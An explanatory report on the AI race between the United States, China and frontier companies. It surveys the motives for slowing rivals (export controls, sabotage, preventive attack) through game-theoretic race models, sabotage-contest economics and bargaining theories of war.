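# The race to become the first AI power, and whether leaders would hold their rivals back

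## What is being raced for, who is racing, and how a rival can be held back

The AI race is the competition among states and companies to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and to turn it into wealth and military strength. The United States and China are the two main states in it. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. The leader is the contestant now ahead in AI capability, and a follower is a contestant trying to catch up. Either can improve its position by speeding up its own work or by slowing down someone else's. Denial is any act meant to slow a rival's AI progress. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk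 of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the remark as one sign that Americans have come to think of AI as a race.

An AI power is a state or company whose AI is strong enough to raise its rank in economic or military strength. The term has no settled definition. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's overview from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses it without defining it, for the United States and China at the top and for "middle AI powers" such as Japan, India and the Gulf states below them. Rank is relative, so a contestant whose AI keeps improving still loses its place if someone else's improves faster. Slowing a rival can therefore help it as much as a breakthrough of its own.

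### Different finishing lines

People who talk about winning the race have different goals in mind. The nearest is having the best model, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) observe in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the leading laboratories swap places on public rankings from month to month. A more distant goal is human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, each used their own definition of AGI, but most of the definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across many fields and with some independence. Jackson (2026) notes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that some specialists now doubt anyone would recognise the moment AGI was reached.

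A more distant goal is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next, stronger generation of AI. Partial forms already exist, since AI agents write much of the code in AI companies. The finishing line is the full form, in which AI does the research without people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "intelligence recursion" in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Together, the copies would do roughly the work of a million researchers. If this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The tenfold figure is assumed rather than measured, but it shows why a lead of a few months might matter. At that rate, a contestant that starts the process six months early makes five years' worth of progress before its rival begins. Hendrycks and his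 co-authors think this could produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chose to.

Others define winning by how AI is used outside the laboratory. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has said of military AI that "speed wins". David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, measured victory by market share and said winning would mean 80 percent of the world using American technology. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race smaller countries can still win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

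How much a country gains by holding back a rival depends on what the race is for. Half a year's delay could settle a race for full recursive self-improvement, but in a race for adoption the rival would probably lose half a year of benefits and little more. Jackson compares adoption to a marathon that starts where the sprint for AGI ends. The benefits arrive over years, and accidents and disruption reduce them, so a country that adopts late but manages the risks well could overtake one that got there first.

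Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is any finishing line. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks, and that even recursive self-improvement would give a lasting lead only if its returns grew exponentially. They expect diminishing returns instead, along with shortages of hardware and electricity. This is a good argument against comparing the race to the Moon landing, as the White House did in its 2025 AI Action Plan. It is a weaker argument that nobody will try to hold rivals back, because a government that believes in a finishing line has a reason to try, whether or not the line exists.

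### Five races at once

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre, 2025) divides these aims into five races between the United States and China. It is the best-known attempt to sort them out, and Jackson adopted its list in 2026 for RAND, an American research organisation. The table shows where Kahl and Mitre thought each country stood.

| Race | Positions in 2025, according to Kahl and Mitre |
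|---|---|
| Building AGI | Narrow American lead, with the top Chinese models months behind |
| Military and intelligence use | American agencies buy slowly and get new models late; China moves commercial technology into its forces more easily |
| Use across the economy | The United States is strong in software, China in manufacturing and robots |
| Supplying the world with chips, data centres and standards | American investment favours rich partners; China offers subsidised, "good enough" systems to poorer countries |
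| The race to the bottom on safety | Both sides feel the temptation to cut corners, and the aim is to stay out |

A contestant can therefore lead in one race and trail in another. China is strong in the physical economy, accounting for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed in factories worldwide in 2024, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The verdict on military use seems outdated. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes how American planners used the Pentagon's Maven system, which ran partly on the commercial model Claude, to select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. One campaign does not show which country is ahead, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Pentagon cannot get good models.

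### The contestants and what they need from each other

A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among about five companies and one between the United States and China. It is open to dispute whether China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and Rendall and colleagues find it "far from clear". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that want lighter regulation. They also warn that China may start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Outside superintelligence, China plainly competes in robots, chips and military AI.

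Companies build the systems, have most of the money and understand the technology better than any regulator. Segal puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. But states control borders, chip exports and power supply permits, and they can switch off a company's product. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

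The American government also depends on AI companies. Segal writes that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces in Iran were still using the company's Claude model. In China, the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it. Segal considers this an advantage, though he grants that the interests of the firms and the party sometimes diverge.

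Chatham House and Brookings agree that none of the middle powers, which include the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states, can match American or Chinese spending. Späth argues that they are in a different contest, where "good enough" is a winning position, because they can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Some also own parts of the supply chain that the superpowers cannot do without, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips. But this leverage has limits. Japan's new national AI project, Noetra, plans to run on about 27,500 processors from Nvidia, an American firm, and Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to decisions in Washington.

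All the competitors draw on the same inputs: compute, talent, data, ideas and money. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of such chips in May 2025, and China had about 15 percent. The two countries are closer on talent, since China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers and the United States attracts the best researchers from around the world. Data includes text and images, and increasingly records from factory machines. Ideas are methods of training and design, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Brookings cites an estimate of $286 billion in private American investment in AI in 2025, more than 23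 times the Chinese figure, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding.

Compute is the easiest of these to keep from a rival, because chips are physical objects and very few firms can make the best ones. According to Späth, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes an estimated 92 percent of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes almost all of the machines that print circuits on them. Ideas are the hardest to keep from a rival, because they spread through papers, products and people who change jobs.

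### From secrecy to armed attack

The methods of denial, in rough order of severity, are these:

1. Secrecy: a leader stops publishing its methods and guards its trained models against theft.
2. Refusing access to models: a company or its government shuts rivals out of the finished product, partly to prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it copies some of its abilities.
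3. Refusing inputs: a firm declines to sell, or a government imposes an export control, a law requiring a licence before listed goods, software or services go to named foreign buyers.
4. Buying up scarce inputs: a contestant takes so many chips, so much electricity or so many researchers that less remains for the others.
5. Sabotage: a state or company damages a rival's training runs, software or equipment, usually in secret.
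6. Armed attack: a state destroys data centres or chip factories by force.

Severe methods do not necessarily work better than mild ones, and several methods are hard to classify in practice. Secrecy protects less than it seems to. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI said little about how its reasoning model o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth copying, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Buying up inputs to deny them to rivals differs from ordinary growth only in intention, since a company that fills an enormous data centre takes chips off the market either way.

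Followers can also use sabotage and armed attack, and may have more reason to do so than leaders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that attacks, or the threat of them, can stop a front-runner from gaining a big advantage, though better cyber defences might make this harder. Unlike an air strike, a cyberattack may never be traced to its source, which weakens any threat to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that the United States or China would strike openly, mainly because both have nuclear weapons, but makes an exception for strikes on a leader whose AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that plans to bomb data centres blur the line between economic denial and armed conflict, and that such plans become thinkable once people see AGI as a decisive weapon.

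### Three motives that look alike

A government may withhold chips from a rival simply to stay ahead. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sees this motive behind Washington's policy, which he describes as maximum acceleration together with maximum denial. He traces the motive to the belief that whoever finishes first wins a permanent advantage.

A leader may instead want to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a separate task from competing with other great powers. They want to keep AI chips and stolen models away from terrorists and small pariah states that might use them to make biological weapons, and they say China shares this interest with the United States.

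A leader may also want time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it on safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues are not persuaded, because the plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States benefited from its lead, and that the US government would want to use that lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so.

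The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. Legally, it was an export control against foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, which suggests fear of misuse. Yet the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. Officials in Tokyo or Berlin could not tell whether the order was a precaution or a test of American leverage.

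A government's motives are easier to judge from its conduct over a longer period than from a single order. A government that feared the spread of dangerous capabilities would restrict careless allies and domestic firms as well as its main rival, and one that was trying to gain time would at some point slow its own laboratories. If a government does neither, it is more likely restricting its rival to stay ahead, whatever officials say in public.

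### What each kind of evidence can settle

Formal models and strategic theory can show when holding a rival back would benefit the leader, given assumptions about the size of the prize and the drawbacks of the attempt, but not whether those assumptions are true. There is historical evidence of what leaders in earlier technologies actually did, though none of those technologies could do research on its own successor. War games and surveys are evidence about beliefs. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that beliefs may matter more than the facts, since a state could attack out of fear of a breakthrough that is technically impossible. But players and respondents risk nothing by their answers, so the recorded acts of governments and companies are better evidence of their willingness to hold rivals back. It is harder to tell whether those acts have slowed anyone,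 because that requires estimating how fast the follower would have moved if left alone.

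## Mathematical models of racing and of hindering a rival

A government or company can believe that rushing AI is dangerous and rush anyway, because everyone shares the danger but only the winner gets the prize. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to state this reasoning exactly and find where it fails. Most models of the AI race deal with how fast each contestant goes and how many precautions it drops. An older branch of economics, which studies sabotage, is a better guide to the choice between working faster and slowing a rival down.

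### How a lead makes room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and many later models start from it. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

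A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. The leader has a capability lead L and wants to set its safety level s as high as it can without losing. To overtake it, the follower must cut its safety level below s − L, so winning is worth at most s − L to the follower. Accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the follower. The follower accepts defeat if s(1 − e) is at least s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader therefore chooses L/e, or 1 if L/e is larger than 1, which is the formula in the paper.

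One unit of capability is the amount a team gains by dropping every precaution, so if that would save ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and so an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 lowers the chance to 50 percent. Halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead does, so with an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a 60 percent chance of disaster.

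This is a safety argument for widening a lead, and it applies equally whether the leader speeds up or the follower slows down. It gives some mathematical support to Aschenbrenner's idea of "cashing in" a lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used similar reasoning to defend chip export controls.

But the enmity in the calculation is that of the follower, who decides whether to gamble, and hindering the follower may increase it. A lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.4, and so does a lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 0.75. A leader that extends its lead by cutting off the follower's chips could therefore end up no safer if the follower comes to fear its victory more. The leader could also try to lower the enmity by showing that it would not exploit a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a signalling problem.

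The lead over the nearest competitor is the one that counts. If three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.75, removing the second team entirely raises the first team's lead only from 0.2 to 0.25.

The leader must also know that it is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues solve two other versions of the model, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. In both, the leader's choice of safety level does not depend on the actual gap, so a leader that had unknowingly slowed its rival would be no more careful than before.

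Disaster can be less likely, however, when teams know less about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. Teams that know both capabilities cut corners whenever the race is close, whereas a team that knows only its own does so only when it is weak. At low enmity, the risk can be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when both know both. Secrecy, the mildest form of denial, might therefore make a race somewhat safer, although according to the paper it also makes trust harder to build.

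### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Armstrong's model starts with teams already in the race, whereas Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask whether two countries would choose to hurry, in a RAND report titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country picks a baseline or an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives A, and the loser receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI once the other country has developed it. If both move at the same pace, their chances are equal. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If at least one accelerates, both bear a cost c, which represents misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

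If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but bears c. If the rival accelerates, the country bears c whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too, which raises its chance of winning from x to 0.5. The game therefore depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, numbers chosen only for illustration. Accelerating against a cautious rival then gains a country 16 before the cost is subtracted. The table gives a country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of c.

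| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, yet both countries end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, each country prefers to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. As *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, both players prefer the cooperative one and will choose it if each is sure the other will too.

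Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, calling mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state. In the RAND model, restraint is rational only above a certain level of danger, and only for a state that expects restraint from the other. Nobody has measured A, B or c, so nobody can tell from the arithmetic which game the United States and China are in.

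Some forms of denial can change which game the countries are playing. If accelerating costs 18 and the other numbers stay the same, it gains a country only 16, so restraint is stable. But if each country expects the winner to keep the finished technology to itself, B falls from 20 to 0. Accelerating then gains 20, which is more than it costs, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A country that tries to protect its lead by shutting losers out of the best models therefore gives its rival a stronger reason to race.

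The model assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger to what the first has already created, which is why no country in it ever holds back against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. If the second racer added more than 16 to the cost in the example, holding back would be better even against a racing rival. They also assume that both governments see the same risks and that companies do as their government decides, which is doubtful for the United States.

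In the repeated version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each can punish the other by accelerating for good once it sees the other accelerate. If the smaller returns are the same at either speed, restraint can last only if c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. That chance matters because accelerating first brings an advantage only if AGI arrives before the other side catches up. In the example with a cost of 10, the one-off game was a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game restraint can last as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 62.5 percent.

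A round is, in effect, the time it takes to notice cheating and respond to it. Good monitoring makes restraint easier to sustain by shortening the round, while rapid progress makes it harder by raising the chance of AGI within each round. This is a strong reason to expect restraint to weaken as AGI approaches, when both sides may think one undetected sprint could decide the race. Tan's *The Suicide Region* analyzes the timing using investment theory, in which it is normally better to wait when a project is very uncertain. Tan treats the race as a preemption game, in which waiting loses its value if a rival may move first, to explain why the United States and China are speeding up even though both acknowledge that AGI could end in catastrophe.

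### What changes when one side is ahead

The RAND model gives both countries equal chances, so it cannot show how a lead affects the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses, which means taking full precautions. If a racing state wins, the model assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure from surveys of AI researchers.

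Their model has four main parameters. The capability gap is the size of the lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. C is the cost of losing control, in multiples of the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The last parameter, σ, is technological uncertainty. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

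C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1,

where s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), exp is the exponential function, and P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. P appears because racing pays by taking victories away from the rival, and there is little to take from a rival that was unlikely to win. The follower is therefore more tempted to race than the leader. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even against a racing rival.

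These thresholds produce four outcomes. In harmony, both states pause. In preemption, both race. In the trust outcome, each might pause or race, depending on what it expects the other to do. In subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The table gives the values of C for each outcome, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

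| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

These figures complicate the safety argument for a wider lead. When the cost is 2, two equal states can both pause if they trust each other. If one gains a lead of 0.1, both race, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. At a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses, but the follower races and wins about 38 percent of the time, so the overall risk is about 6 percent. The small lead is the most dangerous of these three positions, and the follower's gamble becomes almost harmless only when the lead is large. In Armstrong's model, a wider lead always helps because the leader can give up just enough safety to make the follower lose hope of winning. States in Roussel's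 model cannot adjust so finely. Governments probably fall somewhere in between, so the case for slowing a rival a little is weaker than the case for slowing it a lot.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. The conclusion depends on an odd feature of their model, in which one state still wins the race, safely, when both pause. They have therefore shown that two states might both choose careful development, which is easier to accept than giving up the prize altogether. In their equations, a higher σ only makes luck more likely to overturn a lead. They interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, which is questionable because someone always builds it in the model. A higher σ does favour pausing, since cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage. At equal capability, doubling σ to 0.2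 lowers the cost needed for a trusting pause from 1.6 to 0.8.

They also argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it reflects public concern more than how much weight a government would give to losing control.

### When hindering beats hurrying

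In none of these models can a contestant harm its rival directly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, adds that choice in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, the two economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Destabilising "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike all intensify the rivalry. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control. Repeated play can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but intensifies the rivalry in Root's, so repeated dealings between two countries do not guarantee restraint.

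Economists often compare sabotage with hard work in a contest where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the leader's effort is x₁ and the follower's is a smaller amount, x₂, the leader wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). One more unit of its own effort raises this chance by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², while one unit less from the follower raises it by x₁/(x₁ + x₂)². Removing a unit of the follower's effort is therefore worth x₁/x₂ times as much to the leader as adding a unit of its own. This ratio is above 1 because x₁ is larger than x₂. The follower's corresponding ratio is x₂/x₁, which is below 1.

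This is because ten units are a larger share of the follower's effort (a quarter of 40) than of the leader's (a sixth of 60).

| What happens | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 60.0% |
| The leader adds ten units of its own | 70 | 40 | 63.6% |
| The leader removes ten from the follower | 60 | 30 | 66.7% |
| The same, but the follower replaces half of the loss | 60 | 35 | 63.2% |
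| The same, but the leader also loses ten units | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Both sides lose a quarter of their effort | 45 | 30 | 60.0% |

To reach 66.7 percent by its own work, the leader would have to add 20 units, twice as many as it took from the follower.

The table compares units of effort, but removing a unit of a rival's effort may cost more than adding a unit of one's own. When the leader's effort is 60 and the rival's is 40, small acts of obstruction are the better use of money only if removing a unit costs less than 1.5 times as much as adding one. A bigger lead raises that limit. By Segal's figures, the United States had about five times China's computing capacity in May 2025, so if compute were the only effort that counted, it would be worth spending up to five times as much to remove a Chinese chip as to add an American one. Five times is an upper limit, because the two countries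 are closer in talent.

Obstruction becomes less attractive if the follower adapts or the leader also suffers losses. If the follower replaces more than about four of the ten units it lost, the leader would have done better to add ten of its own. The leader's losses might come from retaliation or from sales that its own companies gave up. It still gains something unless it loses as large a share of its effort as the follower does. If both lose a quarter, the odds are the same as before and both sides have less to work with. *Against racing to AGI* sees an advantage in this, because threats of sabotage on both sides slow them both down, whereas a race would speed them up. However, a follower that expects to lose may retaliate with force, a possibility that bargaining theories of preventive war examine.

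All of this assumes that the ratio between the two sides decides the contest. In the models of Armstrong and Roussel, the difference between the two sides decides it, so a unit taken from the rival is worth as much as a unit added at home. Which assumption suits AI depends on how effort turns into capability. If every doubling of compute brings the same improvement, a contestant with twice its rival's compute has the same advantage at any scale, so ratios are the right measure and the leader has a special reason to obstruct. If a fixed amount of extra work always gains the same number of months, differences are the right measure, and obstruction is worth choosing only if it takes less effort than an equal gain at home.

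### A third contestant

In a race with more than two contestants, obstructing one rival also helps the others. Suppose each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, and the leader has 40 units of effort while each of two followers has 30. If the leader adds ten units, its chance of winning rises from 40 to 45.5 percent. If it instead removes ten from one follower, its chance rises only to 44.4 percent, while the other follower's chance rises from 30 to 33.3 percent without any added effort. That follower's gain is more than two-fifths of what the obstructed follower loses. In this kind of contest, a leader gains more from removing a unit of a rival's effort than from adding a unit of its own only if it has more than half of the total effort.

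Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, a study of lobbying, concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon because it also helps the victim's other rivals. As the number of rivals grows, each would rather leave the sabotage to someone else. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, compares the benefit to a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they contributed to it.

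If this argument is right, states have more reason to obstruct their rivals than companies do. The United States and China have almost no other rivals at the top, whereas an AI company that damaged one competitor would share the gain with several others. An American company might still welcome export controls, since the government does the work and spreads the expense. But if a third country or an open-weight model could take the obstructed rival's place, states would also have less reason to obstruct.

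Who gets sabotaged also depends on the number of contestants. With three or more, the strongest usually attracts most of the sabotage, because it is the greatest danger to everyone else. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), traces the idea to studies of three-way shooting duels, where the best shooter may not be the most likely to survive because the other two aim at that person first. On this view, a leader far ahead of several followers should expect them all to target it.

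### What happens in real contests

Both surveys report a good deal of evidence from laboratories and sport, and it does not clearly support the idea that leaders obstruct more. Amegashie describes research on 1,422 judo fights around a 2009 rule change that reduced the penalty for unfairly breaking up an opponent's attack. Fouls increased considerably, with weaker fighters more likely to commit them and stronger fighters more likely to be the victims. Researchers have found much the same in German football.

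The football researchers' explanation is that able players get more from honest effort, so they concentrate on it, while weaker players lose less by fouling. This applies only partly to AI. In judo, both fighters can foul equally easily, but in the AI race the leader and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so obstruction may be easier for the leader than for anyone else. A follower without such leverage could still turn to cyberattacks and physical sabotage.

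Contestants seem more likely to sabotage each other when a race is close. Researchers found that jockeys in British horse racing interfere with one another more often in handicap races, where stronger horses carry extra weight to even out the field. In the share-of-effort contest, sabotage also helps more when the contestants are close. Cutting a rival's effort by a quarter raises a contestant's chance of winning by about seven percentage points when the two are level, but by only about two when the contestant already makes 90 percent of the total effort. A leader that is far ahead gains little from extending its lead, which may reassure its rivals, but leads in AI are only a matter of months.

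The size of the prize has the clearest effect on sabotage. In several experiments, contestants sabotaged each other more when the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize was wider. Fouls also became more common in Spanish football after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Amegashie mentions a theoretical model in which, once the prize passes a certain size, contestants put all their additional effort into sabotage rather than better work. Hsueh, in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, finds that sabotage often levels the contestants' chances under a winner-take-all prize, while several prizes can turn it towards weaker rivals and help the strongest performers win. A government that believes the winner of the AI race takes everything should therefore be more willing to obstruct its rivals than one that expects good rewards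 for second place. If the winner's prize is smaller than expected, holding rivals back is also less valuable.

In one experiment, participants committed less sabotage when the others could see who was responsible. Export controls are public, so exposure does little to discourage them. Covert operations against data centres would be closer to the anonymous version of the experiment.

Contestants who expect sabotage put in less effort, and in contests with several rounds they may avoid taking an early lead. An AI developer cannot easily hold back, but it can hide its progress. In Armstrong's model, such secrecy would make developers in close races less reckless. Defending against sabotage also takes resources. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 estimate that American firms spent between 8 and 24 percent of their IT budgets on data security.

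Sports with referees and experiments with small sums of money are good evidence that people respond to the incentives in the models. They are much weaker evidence of how strongly governments would respond, because two nuclear powers face far higher stakes and have no referee.

### Raising rivals' costs

In race models, hindering a rival is worthwhile only because it improves the odds of winning some final prize. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a more immediate motive for what they called "raising rivals' costs". A firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs even if they all stay in the market and its own costs rise too.

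Suppose a large firm sells 100 units at a price of 10 and makes each for 6, for a profit of 400. It then takes a step that raises its own unit cost to 7 but raises its smaller rivals' costs by more. The rivals have to charge more, and the market price rises to 12. If the large firm still sells 100 units, its profit is now 500, because the price rose by more than its unit cost. The advantage could disappear if customers bought much less at the higher price or if a new supplier appeared.

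An AI company that buys up scarce chips or electricity raises the price for itself as well as for others, but it can still benefit if the shortage hurts its competitors more. A safety rule with a large fixed cost can also favor a rich company, which can afford to comply when a small one cannot. Neither case requires a finish line or a decisive advantage, so even people who think the race has no end should expect some obstruction from companies trying to make money.

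An export ban works differently because it helps some firms and hurts others. American AI companies get weaker competitors abroad and more chips at home, while American chipmakers lose customers. A firm that spends its own money to hinder a rival has a reason to stop once the expense exceeds the benefit. Because the chipmakers bear the loss from a ban, a government can keep it going for much longer, especially if it counts the months of its lead but not the chipmakers' lost sales.

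## Theories of sabotage and preventive attack

An export ban doesn't stop a rival from developing AI with the chips it already has, so a government that fears the result may consider sabotage or force. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls such an act a preventive attack if a state uses it to weaken an adversary before a conflict it expects or thinks possible. In a preemptive attack, by contrast, the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

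### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to abuse its strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise later, so a rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Patell and Guest apply this idea to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They credit Robert Powell's 2006 work with the standard example of how a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know each other's aims and capabilities.

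Suppose a leader and a follower are in dispute over something worth 100 points, such as territory or influence. The follower has a p percent chance of winning a war today, but only a q percent chance once the leader has AGI. War costs the follower c₁ points and the leader c₂. Fighting today is therefore worth p − c₁ to the follower. If the follower waits, the leader can later expect 100 − q − c₂ from a war, so it will never leave the follower more than q + c₂. No later settlement can match fighting today if p − c₁ is greater than q + c₂, which rearranges to

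p − q > c₁ + c₂.

The follower has reason to attack when the power it expects to lose is greater than what both sides together would lose in a war.

Suppose p is 50, q is 10 and each side loses 15 by fighting. The follower gets 35 by fighting today and at most 25 by waiting, so it fights. Both sides would do better with an even split, which would give each 50 instead of the 35 each gets from war today. The split fails because a leader with AGI could expect 75 from a war and would have no reason to settle for 50. The table shows how changing one part of the example affects the result.

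| Change to the example | Value of fighting today | Most the follower can get by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 25 | Fight |
| War costs each side 25 | 25 | 35 | Wait |
| The follower keeps a 30 percent chance of winning later | 35 | 45 | Wait |
| The leader has only a 60 percent chance of getting AGI | 35 | 41 | Wait |
| The leader also hands over 12 points now and cannot take them back | 35 | 37 | Wait |

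These figures assume the best terms a stronger leader would accept, and a follower that expects harsher terms will fight sooner. Uncertainty still makes a large difference. In the original example, war makes sense only if the follower is more than 75 percent sure that the shift in power will happen. Patell and Guest point out that a rival of the United States would have to believe three things: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A government that gives each of these an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, is only 51 percent sure of all three.

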